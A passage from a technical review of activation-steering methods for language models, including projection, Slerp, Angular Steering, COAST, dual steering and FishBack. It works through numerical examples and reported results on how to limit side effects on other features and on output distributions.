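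The benefit of timing may not carry over to ordinary language models. The diffusion models revised the whole text between 64 and 1,024 times, so the software could wait for an attribute to form and then stop. An ordinary model chooses each token only once. Encoding and decoding work the same way in both, but the features came from diffusion models, so their separation still needs to be tested in an ordinary model.

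Training can reduce the overlap between features. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that features moved closer to orthogonal when training penalised overlap, but did not become orthogonal on their own. A language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with such a penalty, solved mathematics problems about as well when the penalty was stronger. Such training might reduce the side effects of confined edits, but it gives up steering's advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

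### When a protected feature changes anyway

Projection protects a feature only as well as the feature's direction has been estimated. Suppose the true direction in the worked example is (0, 1, 0), but the researcher's estimate is (0.44, 0.90, 0), which has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one. The projected step is then (0.090, −0.044, 0). It raises the logit by only 0.1 and lowers the protected feature by 0.044, over half the size of the change it was meant to prevent. An equally large error toward the third entry would do less harm, with the protected feature rising by 0.022 and the logit by 0.35. The more harmful errors are those that mix the protected feature with the attribute, which can easily happen when the two occur together in the training texts.

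SKOP's results also depend on the data used for the estimate. Average ability on Llama was 55.5% with the mixed set, but 42.7% when all 4,000 calibration examples came from a reading comprehension set. The lower score is still well above the 26.6% without projection, but it recovers only about half of the lost ability.

Even a well-estimated direction protects only the hidden state at the edited layer. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that this protection can achieve little. They fine-tuned a model on documents about three fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Adding a fixed vector for the first behaviour also produced the second, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of responses for the three characters. The same steering did not produce the second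 behaviour in a model that had not been fine-tuned on the documents.

Hahm and colleagues then computed a vector for the second behaviour at each layer and projected it out of the first behaviour's vector. The second behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of responses, and the intended one still reached 100%. These are the highest rates over many layers and strengths, so small differences mean little, but the projection clearly did not prevent the second behaviour. Later layers may have recreated it from the first. Or the projection may have removed a direction that produces the behaviour when added, while later layers respond to a different one.

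Carrying the protected feature's gradient back from a later layer would address both possibilities. In the earlier example of downstream effects, a neuron added max(0, 5h₁ + h₃ − 1) to the third entry. Protecting the direction (0, 0, 1) doesn't change the original step (0.06, 0.08, 0), which is orthogonal to it, so the third entry still rises by 0.3 one layer later. While the neuron is active, that later entry equals 5h₁ + 2h₃ − 1, and its gradient is (5, 0, 2). Projecting out this gradient direction instead gives a step of about (0.010, 0.096, −0.025). The third entry then stays at 1 after the neuron has acted, and the logit still rises by 0.42.

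SKOP does something similar over a shorter distance, since k_a − k_b is, up to a constant, the gradient of the score gap between two tokens with respect to the query. It protects a quantity that the model is about to compute, which may partly explain why it works. For features many layers away, the calculation is reliable only for short steps. Each protected feature also needs its own backward pass, so protecting 67 behaviours would take 67 backward passes for every gradient step.

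## Can rotation and activation statistics reduce the change to other features?

Projection requires a list of features to protect, but two other approaches don't. One rotates the hidden state toward the attribute without making it longer. The other uses a large sample of ordinary hidden states to estimate which changes would affect other features most.

### How rotation differs from addition

Adding a step δ to a hidden state h usually changes its length as well as its direction:

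‖h + δ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · δ + ‖δ‖²

In the worked example, h = (0, 0, 1) has length 1 and the gradient step is at right angles to it. A step of length 0.1 increases the length of h to 1.005, and a step of length 1 increases it to 1.41. Later components rescale their input, so after the longer step they receive the third entry at 71% of its former size, even though the step did not change that entry.

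Spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, rotates h toward a target direction d instead. For vectors of length 1, the result is

x = αd + √(1 − α²) u

where u is the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to d, and α is the alignment, the cosine between x and d. The software then restores the original length. With d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.6, Slerp turns (0, 0, 1) into (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). Adding 0.75d to h gives (0.45, 0.6, 1), which points the same way but is 25% longer.

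Slerp reaches the chosen alignment with the smallest move that preserves the vector's length. This is the best choice if moves of equal length do equal harm in every direction. Rotation makes little difference for a short gradient step, because the extra length from a step at right angles to h grows only with the square of the step size. It matters more for long steps or many repeated short ones.

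### Rotation in a fixed plane

Slerp rotates in the plane that contains h and d, which is different for every token. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, object that this plane may contain other prominent features of the text. Their method uses one plane throughout. Its first axis b₁ is a difference-of-means direction for the attribute, and its second axis b₂ comes from the main way in which that direction varies across layers. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the edit is

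h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

where the user chooses the angle θ. For example, suppose h is (3, 4, 12), the plane covers the first two entries, and b₁ is (1, 0, 0). Then p has length 5, and rotating it to θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 12). The length is still 13.

A feature along the third entry does not change. A feature along (0, 0.6, 0.8), which is partly in the plane, falls from 12 to 9.6. The method therefore relies on other features being nearly at right angles to the plane. It also cannot raise the alignment above 5/13 (0.38), because it does not change the part of the vector outside the plane. Slerp could raise the alignment further by shrinking the third entry, which is 12 here.

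Vu and Nguyen steered whether models with 3 to 14 billion parameters refused requests. They ran six benchmarks of 100 questions each at ten-degree steps around the circle. Accuracy mostly stayed near the unsteered level, with the clearest drop on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model between 160° and 280°. These results come from an adaptive version that rotates only hidden states already pointing toward b₁. When they rotated every hidden state, two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, with refusal phrases in the wrong language. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to several features sharing the plane, which the method assumes does not happen.

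### When keeping the length helps

The argument for keeping a hidden state's length is that its direction carries its meaning. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe for sentiment was right 92.5% of the time on the original hidden states and 92.4% on the same states scaled to equal length. A probe given only the length was right 53.4% of the time, close to chance. Other models and attributes gave the same pattern.

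But length could still affect how well the steered model works, so Aparin and Gaintseva varied only the length of hidden states after rotating them to a fixed alignment with a difference-of-means vector. They did this at one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. The perplexity columns below show how many times higher the steered model's perplexity was on existing Wikipedia text. The task columns show the average change in truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity scores, in percentage points, where higher is better.

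| Alignment | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task, length kept | Task, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

Length hardly matters in the range where steering is most useful. Keeping the hidden state's length helped only with the weakest steering, and then only slightly. At an alignment of 0.7, the longer hidden state had the lower perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Few people would want to steer that strongly, because going from 0.3 to 0.5 already multiplies perplexity by about four and gains only about one point on the tasks, with either length.

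Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed length crowds out other information. If a hidden state starts at right angles to d, rotating it to an alignment of 0.7 shrinks its original content to 71% of its size, while adding a vector to reach the same alignment leaves that content unchanged. But the next component rescales its input, so it receives the same vector either way. The methods differ when that component adds its output to the hidden state, because the same output makes up a smaller share of the longer hidden state that vector addition produces. A longer hidden state may therefore help by diluting the later layers' response to an unusual input.

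They also added a fixed vector at constant strength, with and without restoring the hidden state's length afterward, and found little difference. This makes it less likely that GrAInS kept its MMLU accuracy because it restores the length. But GrAInS edits every layer, so small changes in length could build up more than they did in this experiment.

Results from complete methods are mixed. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), rotation defended models against harmful prompts better than a matched additive step, and both left the hidden states of harmless prompts largely in place. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested SphericalSteer, a Slerp-based method, at reducing toxicity. On Qwen2.5-7B, SphericalSteer raised perplexity from 22.2 to 68.5, while an ordinary difference-of-means vector raised it to 28.2. On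 Falcon-7B, perplexity was higher with the vector (75.6) than with SphericalSteer (21.5).

The length of ordinary hidden states also varies more in some models than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the length at the last token of a prompt and found a standard deviation of 6% to 9% of the mean in Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. With that much variation, it doesn't make sense to treat all of Gemma's hidden states as points on one sphere, though it still makes sense to keep each token's length unchanged.

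### Are some directions more costly than others?

Many hidden states have the same length and alignment as the one Slerp produces. Aparin and Gaintseva moved away from the Slerp result in several directions while holding both constant. Moving 0.1 radians away raised perplexity by about 5%, and 0.2 radians by about 22%. This fits the earlier rule that the divergence grows with the square of the step. At 0.2 radians, the average rise was 32% to 43% along directions in which ordinary hidden states vary most, compared with 15% to 21% along random ones. They tried only two directions of each kind, but the gap suggests that the harm depends on the direction of the move as well as its size.

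COAST, short for collateral-damage minimizing activation steering, is an attempt to use such differences. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, a separate group from the one behind GrAInS, start from the change in a single feature. If f is the feature's direction, moving from h to x changes its reading by f · (x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all features would measure the total disturbance, but nobody has a complete list of features. COAST uses ordinary hidden states in their place:

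damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the second-moment matrix, the average of h_ref h_refᵀ over a reference sample of hidden states h_ref. The damage is therefore the average of (h_ref · (x − h))², so a move of a given size does more damage along directions in which ordinary hidden states tend to have larger components. The researchers estimated Σ from 100,000 tokens of web text at each place they steered.

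### How COAST chooses the new hidden state

COAST looks for the hidden state x with the least damage, subject to two constraints:

‖x‖ = 1 and d · x = α

The first constraint keeps x at length 1, the length of h after scaling. The second fixes how strongly x points toward the target direction d. In three dimensions, the points that satisfy both constraints form a circle of latitude on a globe whose pole is d. COAST starts at the Slerp result on that circle and moves along the circle to reduce the damage to other features.

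Suppose that d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6. Slerp gives x₀ = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Suppose also that Σ has 1, 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that changing the third entry costs a tenth as much as changing the second. The gradient of the damage is

g = 2Σ(x₀ − h) = (1.2, −0.24, −0.032)

Moving straight down this gradient would break both constraints, so the software removes the parts of −g that would change the length or the alignment. What remains is ξ = (0, 0.138, −0.104), which points along the circle. With r = √(1 − α²) and a learning rate η, the software then follows the arc:

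x₁ = αd + (x₀ − αd) cos τ + r (ξ / ‖ξ‖) sin τ, where τ = η‖ξ‖ / r

With η = 0.3, as in the experiments, x₁ is about (0.6, 0.52, 0.61). The second entry is now closer to its original 0.6 and the third is further from its original 0.8. Changing the first entry does the same damage at every point on the circle. The rest of the damage falls from 0.017 to 0.010, and the lowest possible value is 0.0066. The software could repeat the step to get closer to that minimum, but Nguyen and colleagues took only one step per edit. Finally, the software restores the original length.

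If a change of a given size does the same damage in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the damage is proportional to ‖x − h‖². Slerp already makes this distance as small as the constraints allow. The gradient at x₀ then lies in the plane of h and d, so nothing is left of it after the software removes the parts that would change the length or alignment. COAST therefore returns the same result as Slerp.

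### Large gains over addition, small ones over Slerp

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering whether four models refused requests. They measured general ability on the same six small benchmarks that Vu and Nguyen used. At the same steering success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20 points higher than adding a vector did. Its success rate was also up to 30 points higher than Angular Steering's. Both differences include the effects of Σ and of everything COAST shares with Slerp, so comparing COAST with Slerp is the fairer test of Σ. The figures below are percentages averaged over the whole range of steering strengths.

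| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 | 54.76 | 60.10 | 60.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 | 52.13 | 65.95 | 65.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 | 19.48 | 71.88 | 72.17 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 | 6.93 | 71.41 | 71.39 |

COAST improved both measures on two models, improved one but worsened the other on a third, and did slightly worse on both on Qwen. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much with 100 questions per benchmark. Mathematics may be an exception, since COAST scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher on all four models. It is the only one of the six tests in which the model writes a long answer, so small disturbances have more chance to build up. Most of the advantage over plain addition evidently comes from what COAST and Slerp have in common.

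Nguyen and colleagues suspect that COAST's steps were too large in the cases where Slerp did better. But they also derive a limit on the learning rate below which every step should lower the damage score, and the learning rate they used is within that limit. If the derivation holds, COAST had a lower damage score than Slerp even where its accuracy was lower. Chance could explain this mismatch, or the score may not capture everything that affects accuracy.

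Two details of the set-up help explain why the results are so close. First, the researchers scaled Σ so that its largest eigenvalue is 1. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.01, a single step with η = 0.3 undoes only about 0.6% of the change. Second, they set each token's target alignment to α times the size of its current alignment, for Slerp as well. A token with an alignment of 0.2 can therefore end anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The experiments thus tested weakening and reversing an attribute, and most tokens moved only a short distance, which left COAST little damage to avoid.

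The best evidence for the damage score comes from Qwen2.5-14B, where its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks as the strength of COAST and plain addition varied. However, stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy whatever Σ contains, so the plain distance ‖x − h‖ might correlate with accuracy just as well. A better test would compare accuracy across edits of equal length with different damage scores.

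COAST generated text only 0.9% to 4.0% more slowly than the unsteered models, and at most about 1.5% more slowly than Slerp.

### Rare features can be important

Σ measures how strongly a direction is active in ordinary text, which may differ from how much a change in that direction matters. For example, two features at right angles might each have a strength of 1 when present, with one appearing in half of all tokens and the other in one token in 10,000. They contribute 0.5 and 0.0001 to Σ along their own directions, so the penalty for the same change is 5,000 times smaller along the rare one. COAST would favor putting the change there even if the rare feature marks a request for dangerous help or a sign that the user is in distress.

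In the example above, COAST reduced the change to the second entry by changing the third more. The third entry shifted by 0.16 under Slerp and by 0.19 after one step of COAST, and it would shift by 0.24 with enough steps to reach the minimum. If the third entry carried a rare but important feature, COAST would have made the side effect on that feature worse.

Σ can also favour moves that take a hidden state out of its ordinary range. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the move along the second entry was the risky one, yet if both entries average zero, Σ penalises it 10,000 times less than an equal move along the first. Aparin and Gaintseva's perplexity results support using Σ, since moves along high-variance directions did more harm. But those results are for average performance on Wikipedia text, which gives little weight to rare features.

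Nguyen and colleagues allow for a different Σ. A user could estimate it from text relevant to a particular application, or give chosen features extra weight by adding w f fᵀ to Σ for each feature f. As w grows, the second option approaches the hard projection of the previous section, and like that projection it requires a list of features to protect. The published experiments used only general web text, so how well weighting works is unknown.

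### Could a probe's gradient supply the target?

COAST uses its gradient to lower the damage once someone has chosen a target direction d, not to look for the attribute as PPLM and K-Steering do. In the experiments, d was a fixed difference of means at each steering location.

The direction d could instead come from a probe's gradient at the current hidden state. To a linear approximation, the rise in the attribute score depends only on d · (x − h), which the alignment constraint fixes. COAST would then choose the least damaging hidden state among all those with the same length and predicted rise. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test it. With a nonlinear probe, the prediction would hold only for short moves.

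Researchers have tested gradient steps that keep the length, but without Σ. COBRAS, from Dalili and colleagues, compares the current hidden state with nearby examples of desired and undesired behaviour and follows a gradient toward the first group and away from the second. It removes the part of the gradient along the hidden state x, divides the rest by its length to get a unit vector v, and moves through an angle Δ:

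x ← x cos Δ + v sin Δ

It then recomputes v and repeats. On Llama-3.1-8B, COBRAS raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 43.0% to 68.1%, compared with 63.5% for SphericalSteer and 62.5% for ODESteer. Replacing the rotation with straight steps worsened results on both the intended task and other tasks. ODESteer did well here, so its poor results in Yang and colleagues' tests, which used far more varied concepts, may not apply to every task. COBRAS kept MMLU and mathematics accuracy near the unsteered level, but much of this came from a gate that turns off steering for unfamiliar prompts.

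The choice of d may matter more than the correction by Σ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared fixed directions on three models, ranging from a probe-like direction that adjusts for how hidden states vary within each class to the difference of means. They set the strength of each direction so that all caused the same KL divergence on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the attribute best was. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, and also under rotation in the four cases that reached the same divergence.

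An intermediate direction sometimes worked best. For sentiment, its effect was 27% to 56% stronger than that of the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The study calculated its directions from a formula, and probes trained in the usual way may behave differently.

Sadeghi and Becker note that multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the hidden states gives a vector along the difference of means, if the probe is the one that best separates the two classes under this formula. In the same two-entry example, the probe's weights were 1 and 10. If the two entries vary independently, multiplying each weight by its entry's variance gives (1, 0.001), so steering moves almost entirely along the first entry instead of the second. With a nonlinear probe, the software could apply the same multiplication to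 each new gradient, but the product would no longer be guaranteed to lie along the difference of means.

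## Can the model's own output distribution choose a less disruptive direction?

Multiplying a gradient by a covariance matrix gives a different step. The same gradient can give different steps because it describes how the score responds to every possible move, and choosing one move also requires a rule for which moves count as equally large. The normalised gradient step is best when the rule is Euclidean length, but a different move would be best under another rule.

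Euclidean length depends on the units in which the model stores its numbers. In the worked example, the gradient of the probe's logit is (3, 4, 0), and the step (0.06, 0.08, 0) raises the logit by 0.5. Suppose an engineer stores the second entry at ten times its size and makes the next layer and the probe divide it by ten before using it. The model's output stays the same, but the gradient becomes (3, 0.4, 0). The gradient step that raises the logit by 0.5 is now (0.164, 0.022, 0). In the old units this is (0.164, 0.002, 0), so the second entry, which changed most before, now barely changes.

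*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes this point for any invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a change leaves the next-token probabilities the same, so how far a move shifts those probabilities is a measure of its size that does not depend on units. COAST, from Nguyen and colleagues, also replaced Euclidean length, but with a measure derived from ordinary hidden states.

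### Dual steering

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call the usual practice of adding a probe's weights to a hidden state a "type mismatch". A probe β is a rule for turning a hidden state into a score, while a step is a change in the hidden state. When the engineer made the second entry ten times larger, the probe's weight on it became ten times smaller, so the result of adding the weights to the hidden state depends on the units.

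Their method, dual steering, adds β to a second description of the final hidden state. If γ_y is the unembedding vector of token y, the model's predictions are

p(y) = exp(h · γ_y − A(h)), where A(h) = log Σ exp(h · γ_y)

The dual coordinates are the gradient of A, which equals the average unembedding vector, weighted by probability:

φ(h) = ∇A(h) = Σ p(y) γ_y

These coordinates shrink and grow with the units in the same way as β, so the two can be added consistently:

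ordinary steering: h_t = h₀ + tβ

dual steering: φ(h_t) = φ(h₀) + tβ

Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with the opening "He is my" and the words "father", "mother" and "friend". Steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Suppose the three unembedding vectors are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden state is (−1.39, −0.29). The logarithm of the odds of "mother" against "father" is then 2h₁, so the probe is β = (2, 0). Steering until the two words are equally likely gives:

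| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Dual steering | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 |

Ordinary steering leaves the logit of "friend" unchanged, but its probability nearly doubles because "father" loses more probability than "mother" gains. The dual coordinates start at (−0.75, 0.15), the second of which is the probability of "friend". Dual steering holds that probability fixed because the second component of β is zero. The resulting hidden state is (0, −1.04), so dual steering also lowers the logit of "friend", which the probe does not use.

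### When dual steering is optimal

The theorem behind dual steering assumes that a logistic probe β gives the right attribute probability for every hidden state. Under this assumption, if one of the final hidden states h with a chosen probe score β · h = c gives predictions with the smallest KL divergence from those of the original state h₀, then it satisfies φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tβ for some t, so it lies on the dual steering path.

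This minimises the total change, including the intended one. To say something about side effects, Park and colleagues sort tokens into pairs that differ only in the attribute, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". They then require the probabilities to factorise:

p(male or female member of pair i) = P(male or female) × P(pair i)

Neutral tokens just keep their own probabilities. In words, every pair must split in the same proportion. If "father" is 16 times as likely as "mother", "uncle" must be 16 times as likely as "aunt". The total divergence then separates into two parts:

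total KL = (initial probability of all pairs) × KL(split) + KL(off-target)

The off-target distribution treats each pair as a single item, so it ignores how probability is split within the pair. Holding the probe score constant also holds the first part of the total constant, so whatever minimises the total also minimises the off-target KL divergence. In the example, the total is 0.44 for ordinary steering and 0.40 for dual steering, and the whole difference is off-target.

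The dual coordinates cannot take every value, because they are averages of unembedding vectors. If only male words are likely, no small move reaches φ(h₀) + tβ. The software therefore takes many small steps in the hidden state itself, each along the solution v of

(Cov(γ) + αI) v = β

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and the small number α keeps the equation solvable. It divides v by its length before stepping, so this is still a normalised step, in a different direction.

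Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with four attributes: third-person verbs, verbs ending in "-ing", past-tense verbs, and French instead of English. They chose contexts from web text where the three most likely next tokens together held at least 70% of the probability, and where each lacked the attribute but had a counterpart with it. In a context ending in "to build and", ordinary steering toward the third person gave the unrelated word "to" a large share of the probability along the way, whereas dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

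Ordinary and dual steering both raised the attribute's probability close to 1. Dual steering was generally better at preserving the pairs' total probability, the off-target distribution and the ranking of off-target items, but its advantage depended on the direction β. When β was a difference of average hidden states, ordinary steering also kept the pairs' total probability fairly steady for several attributes, and its off-target KL divergence stayed low, although the ranking could still shift.

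The probes did not fully satisfy the theorem's assumption either. At the same probe score, dual-steered hidden states usually gave the attribute a lower probability than hidden states from ordinary text. A probe that had learned to detect film as well as tone would violate the assumption more seriously, and no choice of distance would correct that.

### Measuring the cost at earlier layers

Dual steering applies to the final hidden state, while most steering happens further upstream. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry the same measure of distance back to earlier layers. The derivation starts from an exact formula for the KL divergence between the predictions at two final hidden states, h and h + Δ:

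KL = A(h + Δ) − A(h) − ∇A(h) · Δ

For a small Δ, the first-order terms cancel and leave ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A. This matrix equals Cov(γ). A step δ at an earlier layer changes the final hidden state by about Jδ, where J again holds the derivatives of the later layers. Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

As in the earlier formula for difference-of-means vectors, δᵀGδ is the variance of the resulting logit changes across possible next tokens.

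Picozzi compared the formula with measured divergences in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The steps were deliberately small, so the agreement is little evidence of how accurate the formula is for strong steering.

With a cost for every step, the best direction follows. Let q be the gradient of the attribute score at the edited layer and ρ the required gain. The task is to make ½δᵀGδ as small as possible while keeping q · δ = ρ. At the minimum, Gδ must point along q, since otherwise some small change would lower the cost without altering the gain. The solution is

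δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (q · G⁻¹q)

If G is the identity matrix, this is the plain gradient step. At the final layer, where J is the identity, it is a small dual steering step.

In the worked example, q = (3, 4, 0) and ρ = 0.5. Suppose G is diagonal with entries 1, 4 and 1, so that changing the second entry of the hidden state disturbs the prediction four times as much as an equal change to the first. Then G⁻¹q = (3, 1, 0), q · G⁻¹q = 13, and the best step is 0.5/13 times (3, 1, 0).

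| Step with a gain of 0.5 | Change in the hidden state | Length | δᵀGδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.06, 0.08, 0) | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Projected to protect the second entry | (0.167, 0, 0) | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| Weighted by G | (0.115, 0.038, 0) | 0.122 | 0.019 |

The weighted step is longer than the plain one but changes the prediction about a third less. Unlike the projected step, it moves both entries, so it suits a user who wants little total change in the prediction and has no particular feature to protect.

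### Directions that cost almost nothing

In real models, G is extremely anisotropic. On GPT-2 Small, its largest eigenvalue is tens of millions of times its smallest. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the software retains 50 of the 4,096 directions, and the equivalent of three to six directions accounts for most of the effect on the next token within those 50.

Using the inverse of such a matrix can produce strange steps. If the third entry in the worked example had a cost of only 0.01 and a small probe weight of 0.1, the best step would be (0.107, 0.036, 0.357), with a total cost of 0.018. The third entry would move the most even though it contributes least to the score, and the total cost would be only 7% lower than that of the previous best step.

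FishBack therefore replaces G with G + αI, where α is the median positive eigenvalue. Here α = 1, which gives a step of (0.097, 0.052, 0.006) with a disruption of 0.020 and nearly removes the strange movement. But αI penalises Euclidean length, so the step again depends on the units of individual entries. Picozzi avoids this by transforming the added matrix along with the coordinates.

FishBack also fixes how closely the step follows the gradient. Let q̂ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and v̂ the part of the solved direction at right angles to it, also scaled to length 1. The applied direction is

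c q̂ + √(1 − c²) v̂

with c = 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. This guarantees some progress toward the attribute at each step, but it means that the method does not apply the optimal direction exactly.

### FishBack against the plain gradient

Wang and colleagues tested three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran", on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each change, they used 50 contexts per layer on the first two models and 100 on Qwen. They steered until the changed forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the total probability of the listed verb forms. They compared two methods' off-target KL divergence at each target that both reached in the same context.

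The plain gradient is the most informative comparison because it left out only the correction v̂. It used the same carried-back gradient and recalculated it at each of up to 30 steps. ReFT and Representation Surgery learn transformations of the hidden state. The other methods add fixed directions, which ITI finds by probing attention heads.

The figures below are median ratios of each method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's. They cover all four tested layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

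| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| CAA (difference of means) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of the last five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The plain-gradient row is good evidence that the choice of distance matters, because nearly everything else was the same. However, the plain gradient did better in 20% of cases on GPT-2 Small, 30% on Llama and 13% on Qwen.

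On Qwen, the plain gradient also reached only 23% to 36% of its targets, depending on the layer, compared with 68% to 75% for FishBack. The 2.45 figure therefore covers only a minority of the contexts. Wang and colleagues say the plain gradient advanced too slowly. This is puzzling because it initially raises the score fastest for a given step length, and they tuned each method's step length separately.

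Another test applied the output layer's matrix H at earlier layers without carrying it back through J. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen, off-target divergence was 1.35 to 3.56 times FishBack's, depending on the layer. On Llama, that comparison was inconclusive. On the two larger models, Qwen and Llama, this method was no better than the plain gradient, so FishBack's benefit depends on accounting for what the later layers do.

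Wang and colleagues compute the measure by removing all the listed verb forms, rescaling the other probabilities to sum to one, and comparing the result before and after steering. This leaves out probability that moves from one verb to another, or from verbs to other words. In the "father" example, the measure would be zero even for ordinary steering, because "friend" is the only word left.

They chose contexts where three of the listed forms together had at least 70% of the probability, so the comparison covers at most 30% of the original probability. This contradicts their argument that the omitted part is small because the listed forms carry little of the probability in those contexts. The comparison also misses the leak into unrelated words that dual steering was designed to prevent.

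### The lost advantage in deep layers

FishBack's advantage mostly disappeared at layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, about three quarters of the way through the models. Only 3 of 36 comparisons with other methods were statistically significant there, compared with 58 of 71 at earlier layers of the same models. On GPT-2 Small, all 18 comparisons were significant even at the deepest layer tested.

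Wang and colleagues attribute the disappearance of the improvement, which had been about a factor of two, to a flatter G. If G's eigenvalues lie between a and b, a plain gradient step causes at most (a + b)²/4ab times as much disruption as the best step. In the worked example, this limit is 1.56 and the actual ratio is 1.52. But in the deepest layers of the larger models, the largest eigenvalue is still about 3,000 to 4,000 times the smallest, so the limit is above 700. The flattening alone therefore cannot explain why the improvement vanished.

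How the gradient is spread over the eigenvectors also matters, because there is nothing to correct when the gradient lies along a single eigenvector. At the deepest layers, a measure of the gradient's alignment with the eigenvectors had rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.62 with FishBack's gain over the plain gradient.

The fixed value of c may also have contributed. In the worked example, the best step has a cosine of 0.82 with the gradient. Lowering the cosine to 0.5 while keeping the same gain gives the step (0.199, −0.024, 0), which has a disruption of 0.042, compared with 0.029 for the plain gradient. The solved directions had median cosines with the gradient of 0.82 and 0.87 at the deepest layers, but 0.71 and 0.68 at the earliest ones, so c = 0.5 overcorrects more in deep layers. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the advantage persisted in the middle layers, where the cosines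 were 0.75 and 0.76. Setting c to the solved direction's own cosine with the gradient would test this explanation.

### What the calculation costs

Building G for an 8-billion-parameter model would take thousands of passes through the later layers. FishBack instead multiplies G by 140 vectors, which is enough to estimate its 50 largest directions. Each multiplication takes two partial forward passes and one partial backward pass, or 280 forward and 140 backward passes per case. Each of the 30 steering steps adds about two passes, with J held at its starting value.

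Each case is a single next-token prediction. Repeating the initial calculation for each token of a 500-token answer would take 140,000 partial forward passes, so FishBack is far from a practical replacement for K-Steering's small classifier or for a fixed vector.

Averaging G over many prompts in advance reduces the computation. Picozzi found that these updates carried over to new prompts and disturbed reference text less than Euclidean updates did. Such an update is as fast to apply as a steering vector, but its direction no longer adapts to the current text.

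### Following curved paths

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) keep steering close to natural behaviour by fitting a curve to hidden states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop in the order of the week.

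Moving along the loop from Monday to Thursday made first Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Moving in a straight line between the same endpoints caused jumps between non-adjacent days and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. Over four tasks, the curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary output distributions than the straight ones. Both paths end at the same hidden state, so the curved path helps only when steering stops partway, as it would for a user who wants a moderate effect.

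The researchers also worked backwards from a natural sequence of predictions to hidden states that would produce it. The paths through these states were closer to the fitted curves than straight lines were, though the match was weaker for ages than for weekdays. So a distance based on outputs and one based on ordinary hidden states can favour similar routes. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) combine the two distances by training a network to approximate output distances from hidden states, which removes the need to fit a curve for each task.

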